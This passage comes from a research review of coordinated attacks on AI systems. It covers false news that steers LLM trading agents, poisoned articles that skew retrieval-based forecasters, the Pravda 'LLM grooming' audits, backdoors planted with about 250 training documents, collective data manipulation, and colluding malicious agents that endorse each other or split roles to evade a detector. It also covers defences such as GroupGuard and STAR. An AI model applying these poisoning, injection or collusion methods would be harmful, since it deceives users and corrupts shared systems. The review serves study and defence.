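Apparent agreement among several sources therefore changed fewer decisions than a single concrete claim. However, two of the five false-fact templates changed every decision on all 15 stocks, so the other three averaged only about 65%. The advantage of a single fact may come mostly from those two templates. The agreement was also invented within one post, so this result does not show how several separate reports would affect decisions.

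The agent's intended action mattered more than the kind of false news. False indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent would otherwise have held, but only 12% when it would have bought, since the real indicators already supported buying. Single false facts changed 69% and 100% of these decisions, respectively. The average share of decisions changed ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon.

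In a second experiment, with 990 runs, the attacker used false news that imitated 22 types of real event to try to cause a particular trade. Of the decisions that changed, 87% went the intended way, and most of the others only cancelled a purchase that the attacker wanted to reverse. False regulatory news changed 67% of decisions, while vague stories about market mood changed 26%.

### The cues that make a report credible

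Small changes in wording could decide whether an attack worked. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from one of the most effective templates, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Presenting a claim as unconfirmed reduced success by 60 to 80%. The drop to zero comes from one template on one stock, with five runs for each wording. If the result holds more widely, it creates a problem for filters, because genuine breaking news also names its sources and sounds urgent.

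A false report that named one company changed only 7% of the agent's decisions about another, so an attacker has to write a separate post for each stock. The attack still worked every time on the three stocks tested, even with up to 240 extra headlines in the feed. But those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the false claim.

### Other models

In most of the experiments, the false item came at the end of the feed, labeled as adversarial. To see how much the position and label mattered, Wang and Saxena also placed the item first, as an ordinary headline. They ran this test on three stocks, using the 12 event templates that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini.

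| Model | Labelled, at the end | Unlabelled, at the start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared immune to the false item until the item's label was removed. The item's position changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects, but it suggests that tests with labelled attacks can make a cautious model look safer than it is.

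Larger models were only partly safer. Five of the strongest attacks had a success rate of 65% against GPT-4o-mini, 44% against GPT-4o and 45% against GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025. False indicators and apparent agreement never misled GPT-4o, which could compare them with the real indicators it had. Single false facts worked on it 93% of the time, because nothing in its data contradicted them. False facts worked on GPT-5 only 43% of the time, but false indicators changed 60% of its decisions. Wang and Saxena did not test the strongest models available in late 2026, which may respond differently.

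### From one account to the whole market

To measure the financial effect, Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. A false item that favoured buying led it to invest about $16,000 in the stock. A single item made little difference to the final balance. A long campaign of false good news left the accounts $1,309 better off on average than without an attack, though one stock accounted for more than half of the total gain. A campaign of false bad news cost $309 on average. The attacker controlled the direction of the trades, but later price movements determined whether they made or lost money.

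In an earlier simulation, *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested coordinated false news on a larger portfolio. Agents had 5,000 dollars to trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index over one month. The researchers replaced the news and social media posts about selected stocks with a matching story of crises and breakthroughs, but left the prices unchanged. These results come from an "adaptive" agent, which chooses its own tools and steps.

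| Information the agent received | Return over the month | Largest share of the portfolio in one stock |
|---|---|---|
| No added news | 7.81% | 39% |
| True news | 11.59% | 80% |
| False news | 5.26% | 77% |

True news had already made the agent bet heavily on single stocks, and false news made those bets worse without making them much larger. A "procedural" agent, which follows fixed steps, earned 5.83% with false news and spread its money more widely. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal return. However, the agent's apparent resistance to false news is unproven, because they give no normal return for this experiment and the same type of agent earned only about 1% without an attack in their other experiments.

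A further attack falsified both prices and news through a compromised data service. The agent spent 78% of its cash during an invented crash, sold everything during an invented recovery the next day, and on the third day acted as if it still owned some shares. The false prices and false news supported each other, but this attack requires control of a data service, which is much harder to get than a social media account.

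Neither study measured an effect on a whole market. Wang and Saxena multiply the 16,000 dollars by the number of agents reading the same feed, which they do not know. They estimate that each agent's order would move the price enough to cost that agent 5 to 20 dollars, and infer that many such orders at once could set off other automatic trading, inflate trading volumes or distort closing prices. Their simulation does not include the agents' effect on prices.

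Their best evidence that agents would move together is that the same false items worked on four models from three companies. But they never ran a large group of agents at the same time, and their results suggest that a group might not react uniformly. Agents that were about to buy responded differently from those about to hold, and agents that already owned the stock did not change their decisions, because they were planning to sell anyway. Investors with different holdings might therefore be less exposed to a single false post than identical agents would be.

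### How a false report passes between agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, so a false report has to pass between them before it affects a trade. Wang and Saxena compared three ways of arranging the agents, each ending with the same trading agent. In the linear pipeline, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader. In the star, three analysts report to an agent that combines their views for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

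| Arrangement | All five kinds of false news | Single false fact | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| Linear | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Star | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 100% | 88% |

The false claim appeared in at least one intermediate report in every run, whatever the arrangement. In the star arrangement, the combined report was more cautious than the original claim, and the trader usually did nothing. In the debate arrangement, the analysts repeated the claim to one another until it looked like a consensus.

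These rates compare each pipeline with what the single agent would have done. The rates are 31% for the linear pipeline, 10% for the star and 84% for the debate when each pipeline is compared with its own decisions without an attack. The experiment used only eight stocks, and the star traded only one of them without an attack. A pipeline that ignored most news would score well on this test, and the comparison does not show whether the star would still react to true breaking news.

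Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, measured how much of a false signal gets through each stage. In their system, three analysts study social media, company accounts and news, and a coordinator combines their reports. The attacker floods the social media feed with negative posts about Apple. For each agent, the researchers calculated the average change in its forecast $f$ over $T$ decisions:

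$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(f_t^{\text{attack}} - f_t^{\text{clean}}\right).$$

When 75% of the posts that the social media analyst read were false, its forecast fell by 1.41 and the coordinator's by 0.59, so the other two analysts offset more than half of the shift. The return over the month was still 4.4 percentage points lower than without the attack. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did little harm, which suggests that the harm came from the false posts' consistent direction.

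A single agent that read everything lost 5.4 points under the same attack, and a system with two coordinators lost 1.4. Sua and colleagues also tested two designs intended as defences. In the first, separate coordinators look for good and bad news. This system lost only 1.3 points, but its final forecast shifted by 0.59, as much as the ordinary system's, so the smaller loss may be partly due to how prices happened to move that month. In the second, three coordinators each compare a different pair of analysts, which reduced the shift to 0.40 and the loss to 0.8 points. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, both designs reduced the shift. These results all come from one stock in November 2021, and false bad news costs an investor money only if the price does not fall.

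In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) used more data, covering four stocks and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced the specific trade the attacker wanted. Three analysts studied prices, social media and news, and the attacker replaced 10% of the news articles. The table shows results for GPT-4.1.

| How the system reaches a decision | Attacker wants a sale | Attacker wants a purchase |
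|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the analysts | 0.7% | 44.2% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading one another's, then an average | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Analysts report one after another | 5.2% | 41.6% |
| One agent combines all three reports | 5.6% | 23.6% |

Majority voting was the safest method against false sales and the least safe against false purchases. On about 45% of the days when the attacker could change the decision to a purchase, at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy, so one misled analyst was enough to complete a majority. Honest analysts rarely voted to sell, so a misled analyst usually lacked the second vote needed for a false sale. When Na and colleagues corrupted two of the three analysts' sources, the attack's success rate for false purchases rose to 68.7%.

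The arrangement most like Wang and Saxena's star, in which one agent combines all three reports, was not the safest in either column. The ranking of the arrangements also changed with the model. With Qwen3, false news led to the sale the attacker wanted in 29% of cases when the analysts revised their reports, compared with 4% under majority voting. This study and Sua and colleagues' study both found single agents easier to mislead overall than teams, but no arrangement was consistently the safest across all three studies.

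The number of changed decisions is also a poor measure of financial damage. In a separate test with a longer chain of agents, Na and colleagues found that false news changed about a fifth of decisions but left the final value of a $100,000 account an average of $4 higher per attempt. Under sustained attack, however, the voting system's advantage over simply holding the assets fell from 12.3 percentage points to 0.3.

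### Several false articles about one event

An attacker can also publish several false articles that seem to confirm one another. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested this on systems that estimate the probability of future events from news. Each system searched 17.4 million articles for ones relevant to a question, summarised the best and gave a probability. The attacker used a language model to write false articles on the subject and added them to the collection. The outcomes of the 500 questions were already known, but the systems could use only articles collected before each forecast date.

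Among the forecasts the attacker could change, one false article moved 56% from a probability below 50% to one above it. Three articles moved 70%, five moved 74% and ten moved 89%. Five balanced articles on the same subject also moved 30% of the forecasts, so the false content did not cause the whole effect. In one case, the forecast probability that the football club Nice would win the French league rose from 25% to 85%, while a prediction market had put it at 1%.

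Selecting articles more strictly made the attack stronger, because the false articles were written for the question and looked more relevant than the real ones. About four of the ten articles kept by the ordinary system were false, compared with almost four of the five or fewer kept by a stricter system.

Lu and Zhang then had the system make one forecast from each article, plus one from no article, and take the median. A single false article now changed only 18% of forecasts, not much more than the 12% that changed by chance. Five false articles still changed 52%, because the forecasts based on them were a majority of the roughly seven used to compute the median. The trimmed mean fails in the same way when there are more false values than it was designed to handle.

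In Lu and Zhang's experiment, articles shifted the average forecast by the same 21 percentage points whether they were labelled as coming from a major news agency, an obscure website or a frequently collected source. Wang and Saxena contrast this with their own finding that removing a named source could stop an attack. However, they changed whether the text cited an authority for its claim, while Lu and Zhang changed the label that shows who published the article. A model could easily ignore the publisher label and still respond to a cited authority.

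The forecasting systems used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and forecast poorly even without an attack. Giving every question a probability of 15%, the share of events that happened, would have produced a smaller average error than any of the unattacked systems achieved. A system with better judgement might rely less on the articles it finds.

### Web pages aimed at chatbots

A chatbot may find a false web page while searching for an answer, or a developer may collect the page as training data for a model. In the second case, the falsehood can reach every chatbot or agent built on that model.

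The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that the network may be intended to influence chatbots.

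A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They reported that the network had published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and that ten leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33% of the time.

A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% linked to the Pravda network. Most of the answers that linked to the network warned that the claims were disputed or unverified, and only four used the links to support a falsehood.

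Nearly all the links appeared in answers to questions about obscure claims that reputable media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they identified it as disinformation.

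The two explanations can overlap. Someone who wants to influence chatbots could deliberately publish on subjects that nobody else covers, and the study acknowledges that data voids can be created artificially. Lawfare distinguishes falsehoods that reach chatbots' answers after spreading widely online from deliberate attempts to put them there, but a chatbot's answer alone cannot show which has happened. Both audits used questions chosen to test known false claims, so neither shows how often ordinary users would see those claims.

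Neither audit shows that the network has poisoned any model's training. The chatbots could search the web, so a chatbot that linked to a recent page probably found it by searching. To detect poisoning, researchers would have to test the models with search turned off, and ideally compare versions trained with and without the network's pages.

### How few documents can poison a large model

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words. They aimed to create a backdoor that made the model output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

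With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, so their share of the largest model's training data was

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data. One such study used 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger training sets offer no extra protection and give an attacker more places to insert them.

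In other tests, Souly and colleagues taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned a finished model to answer harmful requests. In both cases, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned user votes mattered more than their share.

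These results do not show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot repeat a false news story as fact. The clean data contains almost no uses of a rare trigger phrase that could teach the model a different response, but it usually contains many true reports that compete with a false claim about a public event. The Pravda network's 3.6 million articles are more than 14,000 times the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed, but nobody has measured how many it would take to change what a model states as fact. False claims about obscure subjects may need the fewest articles, because they compete with little true information.

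The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers collect from Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training collection. That share amounts to far more than 250 documents, though developers may filter out some of the poisoned ones.

It is also unclear how long such a backdoor would last. The switch to German became less reliable as training continued on clean text, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether any backdoor from the first round of training would survive realistic post-training. Even a backdoor that seemed to be gone might be revived later, as in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments.

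## What coordination adds to an attack

An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor can write all of them alone. If 250 people contribute one document each, they must agree on the trigger phrase to plant the same backdoor. This agreement lets the group reach a threshold that no member could reach with a single document. Attackers who work together can also share information, take on different roles and support one another's false claims.

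Some attacks gain little from coordination. Yao and colleagues' attacker shifted a market of ten firms by deceiving one of them, and Qu and colleagues' phantom cars saved almost as much time when they learned to deceive separately as when they learned together. To find out what coordination adds, researchers have to compare a coordinated group with the same number of attackers acting independently.

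### Reaching a threshold

The clearest theory of thresholds comes from research on ordinary users. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) considers a platform that trains a classifier on its users' data, such as a freelancing website that predicts people's skills from their résumés. Some freelancers agree to insert the same unusual character into their résumés and to label themselves with the same skill. If the classifier learns the connection, it will predict that skill for anyone whose résumé contains the character.

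If a share $\alpha$ of users takes part, the platform learns from the mixture

$$\mathcal{P} = \alpha \mathcal{P}^* + (1-\alpha)\mathcal{P}_0,$$

where $\mathcal{P}_0$ is the distribution of unaltered data and $\mathcal{P}^*$ that of the group's altered data. Let $g(x)$ be a person's data $x$ with the signal added (here, the character), $y^*$ the label the group wants and $f$ the trained classifier. The group's success is the probability that the signal works for a randomly chosen person:

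$$S(\alpha) = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{P}_0}\{f(g(x)) = y^*\}.$$

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the simplest form of the resulting theorem, for a classifier that makes the best possible predictions on the mixture:

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

Here $\xi$ is the share of unaltered data that already contains the signal. The classifier can give the wrong label to a given kind of résumé with the signal only if unaltered résumés of that kind are at least as common as the group's. Unaltered résumés with the signal have a total weight of $(1-\alpha)\xi$, so the group can lose at most that much of its own weight of $\alpha$, which gives the bound.

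Suppose the site has 30,000 résumés and one in 2,000 already contains the character, so $\xi = 0.0005$. A group of 30 has $\alpha = 0.001$, which guarantees a success rate of at least $1 - 999 \times 0.0005$, or 50%. A group of 150 has $\alpha = 0.005$, which raises the guarantee to $1 - 199 \times 0.0005$, or 90%. If those 150 people each chose a different character, each as common as the original, every character would appear in one altered résumé and about 15 unaltered ones, and the theorem would not guarantee any success.

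The bound also gives an upper limit on the critical mass, the smallest group that can reach a chosen success rate $S^*$:

$$\alpha \le \frac{\xi}{1 - S^* + \xi}.$$

A rarer signal therefore needs a smaller group. The group can also be smaller if, among unaltered résumés with the character, the most common label is not much more frequent than the target label. If the gap is only 20 percentage points, the term subtracted from 1 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and 30 people are enough for the 90% guarantee.

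Under the theorem as stated, one person could succeed alone with a signal that nobody else uses, because $\xi$ is then zero. Real classifiers rarely learn a rule from a single example. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, account for this with a number $\varepsilon$ for how far the classifier may depart from the data. Even with a unique signal, the group's share has to exceed $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ for a guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 30 of the 30,000 users.

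Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 real résumés, with a language model that predicted ten computing skills. Over more than 2,000 training runs, the group achieved near-perfect success with fewer than 100 altered résumés when it could change both text and labels, and with a few hundred when it could change only the text. The position of the character hardly mattered as long as no other résumé contained it. As the theory predicts, the group needed fewer members when the researchers weakened the competing patterns by randomising some of the other users' labels.

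### What a group can work out before it acts

The members of a real group do not know how common their signal is across the platform, and altering their data may put them at risk. Gauthier and colleagues show how members can estimate their chance of success before altering any data. The members pool their data and count how often each form of the signal occurs with each label. They can then calculate a minimum success rate if they are typical users, know how many users the platform has, and assume a value for $\varepsilon$.

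The calculation treats each form of the signal separately. Some forms have stronger links to other labels and take a larger group to overcome, so the guaranteed success rises in steps as the group grows. The method also improves the plan for members who cannot change their labels. Those who already have the target label add the signal, and the others keep it out of their data, so every altered example with the signal supports the target.

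The reliability of the estimates depends on the number of members, not on their share of the platform. For $n$ members and an accepted error probability $\delta$, the allowance for error in one estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.12 for a group of 100 (1% of 10,000 users) and 0.012 for a group of 10,000 (1% of a million). A group with the same share of users can therefore plan much better on the larger platform, and Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more vulnerable.

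These guarantees are very cautious, however, and for now a group that waited for one would probably wait much longer than it needed to. For a group with 1% of the users and a rare signal, the formula guarantees nothing until the allowance falls below half a percentage point, which takes about 60,000 members. In Hardt and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 100 were enough. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their error formula is loose for rare events and that other formulas could replace it.

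### Groups that get in each other's way

Several groups may try to influence the same platform without knowing about one another. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Groups that succeeded almost every time on their own could succeed only about 25% of the time when both acted at once.

Some of these conflicts were predictable, because both groups used the same character to promote different jobs. But groups with different characters and jobs could also clash, because the language model's tokenizer, which splits text into units, treated two characters it had never seen as the same one. When the groups used two characters that appeared occasionally in ordinary résumés, they did not clash, and small groups even helped each other.

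The researchers also simulated groups that changed their film ratings to influence a recommendation system. Two groups helped each other when both promoted films or both tried to push films down the rankings. A group that promoted films and a group that demoted other films hindered each other, even when their members had very different tastes.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, work out when groups help or hinder one another. Suppose $M$ groups of equal size together make up a share $\bar\alpha$ of the users. For one form of the signal, let $p$ be its share of a group's altered data. Let $\Delta$ measure how much more strongly each of the other groups links it to a competing label than to the first group's target. Finally, let $\kappa$ combine the resistance from unaltered data with the allowances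 for estimation error and an imperfect classifier. The first group has a guarantee for that form of the signal if

$$p > (M-1)\Delta + \frac{M}{\bar\alpha}\,\kappa.$$

Suppose four groups each have 10% of the users. If all four link the signal to the same label, $\Delta = -p$ and the condition becomes $0.4p > \kappa$, as for a single group with 40%. If the other three do not use a group's signal, $\Delta = 0$ and the condition is $0.1p > \kappa$, as for that group acting alone. If the other three all link the signal to different labels, $\Delta = p$ and the condition fails unless the rest of the data already favour the group's target.

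In simulations where four groups together made up 40% of the users, the average guaranteed success was as high as 97% when groups of similar size had the same target, and close to zero when they had different targets. Battiloro and colleagues also trained actual classifiers on data altered by two groups at once. Measured success reached the guaranteed level in 118 of 120 comparisons, although in more than a quarter of them the guarantee was too weak to rule anything out.

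A single group can hinder itself in the same way if its members make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studies groups in which some members insert the wrong character or put the right one in the wrong places. These errors sometimes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to less than 60%. A group made up of 0.25% of users, with a 10% error rate, did better than one made up of 0.5% of users, with a 40% error rate. The larger group still had more members who followed the instructions correctly (0.3% of all users compared with 0.225%), so the mistakes must have done active harm. An infiltrator who spreads wrong instructions could therefore damage a campaign more than a member who does nothing.

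### Fair bargaining or an attack?

Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, users and platforms have different goals, and users may legitimately coordinate the data they share to pursue their own. Many of their examples concern gig workers, whose pay and working hours depend on algorithms and who have no chance to negotiate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention strategies to raise prices on ride-hailing platforms and to win more listeners for underrepresented musicians. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes neighbourhood associations that edit the records they give a city so that its classifier recommends the measures they need against heat or flooding, such as one that documents repeated floods and asks for rain gardens.

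The opposing view is that a group with a good cause is still poisoning data in the technical sense, and that a hidden character that triggers a chosen label is still a backdoor. Gauthier and colleagues compare such a group to a cartel and present their theory as a new interpretation of limits on data poisoning. The group can also harm people other than the platform's owner. If the classifier labels freelancers as having a skill they lack, clients hire the wrong people and qualified applicants lose work.

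Karan, Karahalios and colleagues object to the terms "attackers" and "defenders" because they imply that the system is worth defending. They do not claim that all collective action is beneficial, and they accept that others could misuse their findings. The examples differ in ways that the mathematics leaves out. The neighbourhood association adds true evidence of a flood, while the freelancers may be claiming a skill they do not have.

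Technical defences cannot make this distinction either. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studies differentially private training, which protects people's privacy by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise. The paper found that this training also makes it harder for a group to influence the model. A platform that adopts it therefore gains some protection against coordinated fraud, but its workers and users lose some of their bargaining power.

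### Sharing information and dividing the work

Malicious agents inside a team may each see only part of what is happening. Sharing their observations cannot make their best possible attack worse, because they can ignore the extra information and use any plan they had before. *CAMA* (Niu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for cooperative teams, using a result by Blackwell on comparing sources of information.

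The argument applies only to the best attack possible with each set of information. Extra information may distract an attacker that has to learn by trial and error, and messages between attackers may take resources to send or reveal the attackers. The theorem also allows the gain to be zero, so only experiments can show whether sharing is worthwhile.

Niu and colleagues tested coordinated attacks in StarCraft battles on four maps, with two to four malicious agents in each team. The other agents had finished learning, so this was an attack at run time, not data poisoning. Attackers that shared their observations scored between 0.07% and 6.5% higher than the best of five methods in which attackers acted separately. The gains were generally larger on maps with more varied units. On one map, one of the separate methods scored lower with four attackers than with three. Niu and colleagues suggest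 that the attackers interfered with one another, but the scores with four attackers varied enough between runs that chance could explain the drop.

The attackers could also divide the work, so that at any moment some behaved normally and passed on what they saw while the others did the damage. A detector flagged them 17 to 46% less often than when all of them attacked all the time, depending on the map and the number of attackers, while the attack score fell by only 2 to 10%. Attacking less often would reduce detection by itself, so the researchers also assigned the roles at random while keeping the frequency of attacks about the same. The detector flagged these attackers about as often, but they did less damage. The benefit therefore came from choosing the right agents to attack at each moment.

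These gains are modest for an attacker that mainly wants to do damage. Sharing information added at most a few percent, and dividing the work made the attack weaker but harder to notice. Both might matter more in a task where each agent sees less of the whole.

### Agents that back one another up

Colluders can also make a false claim more convincing by appearing to confirm it independently. Lu and Zhang found this effect with false news articles, all written for a single attacker. In a group discussion among language-model agents, colluders can also respond to objections and to one another.

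Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *GroupGuard*, put two malicious agents in a group of five, which discussed each question for up to three rounds. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics and programming. In the independent attacks, the malicious agents either confidently stated false facts or had instructions to behave disruptively. In the colluding attacks, they endorsed each other's claims, worked together to discredit one honest agent, or rejected everything the honest agents said. The table shows how often the group gave a wrong answer under the most successful attack of each kind.

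| Model | Independent attackers | Colluding attackers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4% | 54.4% |

Collusion raised the success rate by 7 to 19 percentage points. Some of the increase may be due to the instructions, because the colluders received different tactics as well as an ally. An agent told to attack everyone else's reasoning might do more harm than one told to state false facts, even without a partner.

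*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared independent attackers with two kinds of colluders. One kind followed a fixed pattern. The other adapted to the discussion, with a malicious agent endorsing an ally's argument if it was persuasive and offering a new one if it was not. After the discussion, the agents decided by majority vote. The table gives averages over three sets of questions and three models.

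| Malicious agents | Group gives the attacker's answer | Group gives the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Act independently | 61.4% | 35.7% |
| Collude in a fixed pattern | 64.2% | 33.3% |
| Adapt to one another | 67.2% | 30.3% |

Adaptive collusion added about six points to the attackers' success, roughly twice what the fixed pattern added. The effect depended on how well the group resisted independent attackers. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old model, already gave the attacker's answer to 94.5% of the logic questions when attackers acted independently, so collusion could add little. The largest gain was with GPT-5-Nano on general knowledge, where the attackers' success rose from 43.75% to 59%. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

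The two studies also propose different defences. In GroupGuard, a monitoring agent records which agents support or question each other, and flags clusters that praise one another and criticise outsiders. The system then asks the suspects test questions designed to tempt malicious agents into revealing themselves, and blocks all messages from those that fail. Its average detection accuracy was between 71% and 88%, depending on the model and the type of collusion. That was at most 2.4 percentage points better than an existing detector, G-Safeguard, and slightly worse in one of nine comparisons, but GroupGuard needs no training data. In one experiment with agents that endorsed each other, the test questions raised accuracy from 63% to 83%. Tao and colleagues warn that colluders could adapt by imitating normal discussion.

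In Luo and colleagues' defence, STAR, a language model examines each sentence the agents write, marks factual errors and writes corrections. If an agent's errors add up to more than a set limit, the system adds the corrections to its message and excludes it from the final vote. With STAR, the groups answered 70.0% of questions correctly under independent attack and 69.6% under adaptive collusion. Without it, collusion had lowered their accuracy by more than five points. STAR almost eliminated the advantage of colluding, probably because a false sentence is no harder to refute when two agents repeat it.

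However, this works only if the checking model can recognise the errors. On the logic questions, groups of GPT-5-Nano agents under adaptive attack answered correctly 41% of the time with STAR and 52% of the time with G-Safeguard, which looks for suspicious agents instead of false sentences.

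## Why inputs from many sources are hard to check

Luo and colleagues' defence worked when the checking model could recognise a false sentence. A depot that receives travel times from ten robots usually has no measurements of its own to check them against, so it can only examine how each report arrived and compare the reports with one another.

### Three questions about one report

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message. Suppose a robot signs a report that a bridge takes eight minutes to cross. The recipient can check whether anyone altered the report on the way, because any change makes the signature invalid. The signature only partly confirms who sent the report, since a thief who copied the robot's key could sign just as well. It doesn't show whether the crossing really takes eight minutes.

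Many of the checks in earlier sections establish what was sent or who handled it, but not whether it is true. Relaying messages over two hops recovers what a robot sent, and fingerprints on training samples show which model processed a text. A source's name in a news story proves even less, since anyone can type it.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues argue in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that learning systems should train only on signed data, but add that signed data can still mislead because real users have reasons to promote particular views or products. For example, people who help a website moderate hate speech disagree about which words are abusive, so a user who labels words strategically can always claim to be giving an honest opinion.

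### Two against two

Suppose four robots score the same bridge, and honest robots always agree. Two report 10 and two report 2. The correct score could be 10, if the two low reports are false, or 2, if the two high reports are false. The depot receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any rule for combining them gives the same answer. An answer of 6 is wrong by 4 in both cases, and any other answer is wrong by more than 4 in one of them.

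A fifth robot would settle the matter if at most two could be lying, because any three matching reports would include an honest one. This fails when honest reports can differ, as in Hairi and colleagues' impossibility theorem for private rewards. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (Wu and Shi, 2026) shows how large the error can be. Suppose three sources report $-a$, $0$ and $a$, and the server knows that exactly one report is false. Every rule for estimating the honest average is then wrong by at least $a/2$ in at least one of the three possible cases.

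### False reports inside the honest range

Suppose ten robots cross the bridge with different loads at different hours, then score it. Seven are honest and report 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which average 5. The other three all report 8 to get the group to use the bridge instead of a tunnel that everyone knows is worth 5.5.

| Rule for combining the reports | Score for the bridge |
|---|---|
| Average of the seven honest reports | 5.0 |
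| Average of all ten | 5.9 |
| Average after dropping three at each end | 6.5 |
| Median of all ten | 6.5 |

No single report looks odd, since an honest robot also gave the bridge an 8. Yet the group now prefers the bridge to the tunnel under every rule it could apply. Trimming does worse than plain averaging here because it removes the honest 2, 3 and 4 from the low end but leaves one 8 at the high end.

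Even a better rule for combining the reports could not settle which route to choose if the depot knows only that at most three robots are lying. The honest robots' average for the bridge could be as low as 5 (if three of the 8s are false) or as high as 7.14 (if the 2, 3 and 4 are false), and the tunnel's score of 5.5 lies within that range. If the honest robots had all reported between 4.9 and 5.1, trimming would have kept the bridge's score between those values, and the depot would have chosen the tunnel.

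Farhadkhani and colleagues give a limit for groups of any size. If $F$ of $N$ sources may be false, no learning method can guarantee an error smaller than

$$\frac{F}{N-F}$$

times the largest distance between two honest sources. If half the sources or more may be false, no guarantee of this kind is possible. With three liars among ten robots and honest scores up to 6 points apart, the limit is about 2.6 points. If the depot also knows that all honest scores lie between 2 and 8, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 1.3.

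### Lower bounds for learning from unlike sources

A system that trains a shared model usually collects gradients instead of scores. A source's gradient shows how its error, or loss, would change if the model's parameters $\theta$ changed a little. Sources with different data send different gradients even if they are all honest. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe how much the honest sources $\mathcal{H}$ may differ with two numbers, $G$ and $B$:

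$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}}\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}(\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is source $i$'s loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the average loss over the honest sources. The average gradient is zero at the best shared model, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains there. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement grows as the model moves away from that point.

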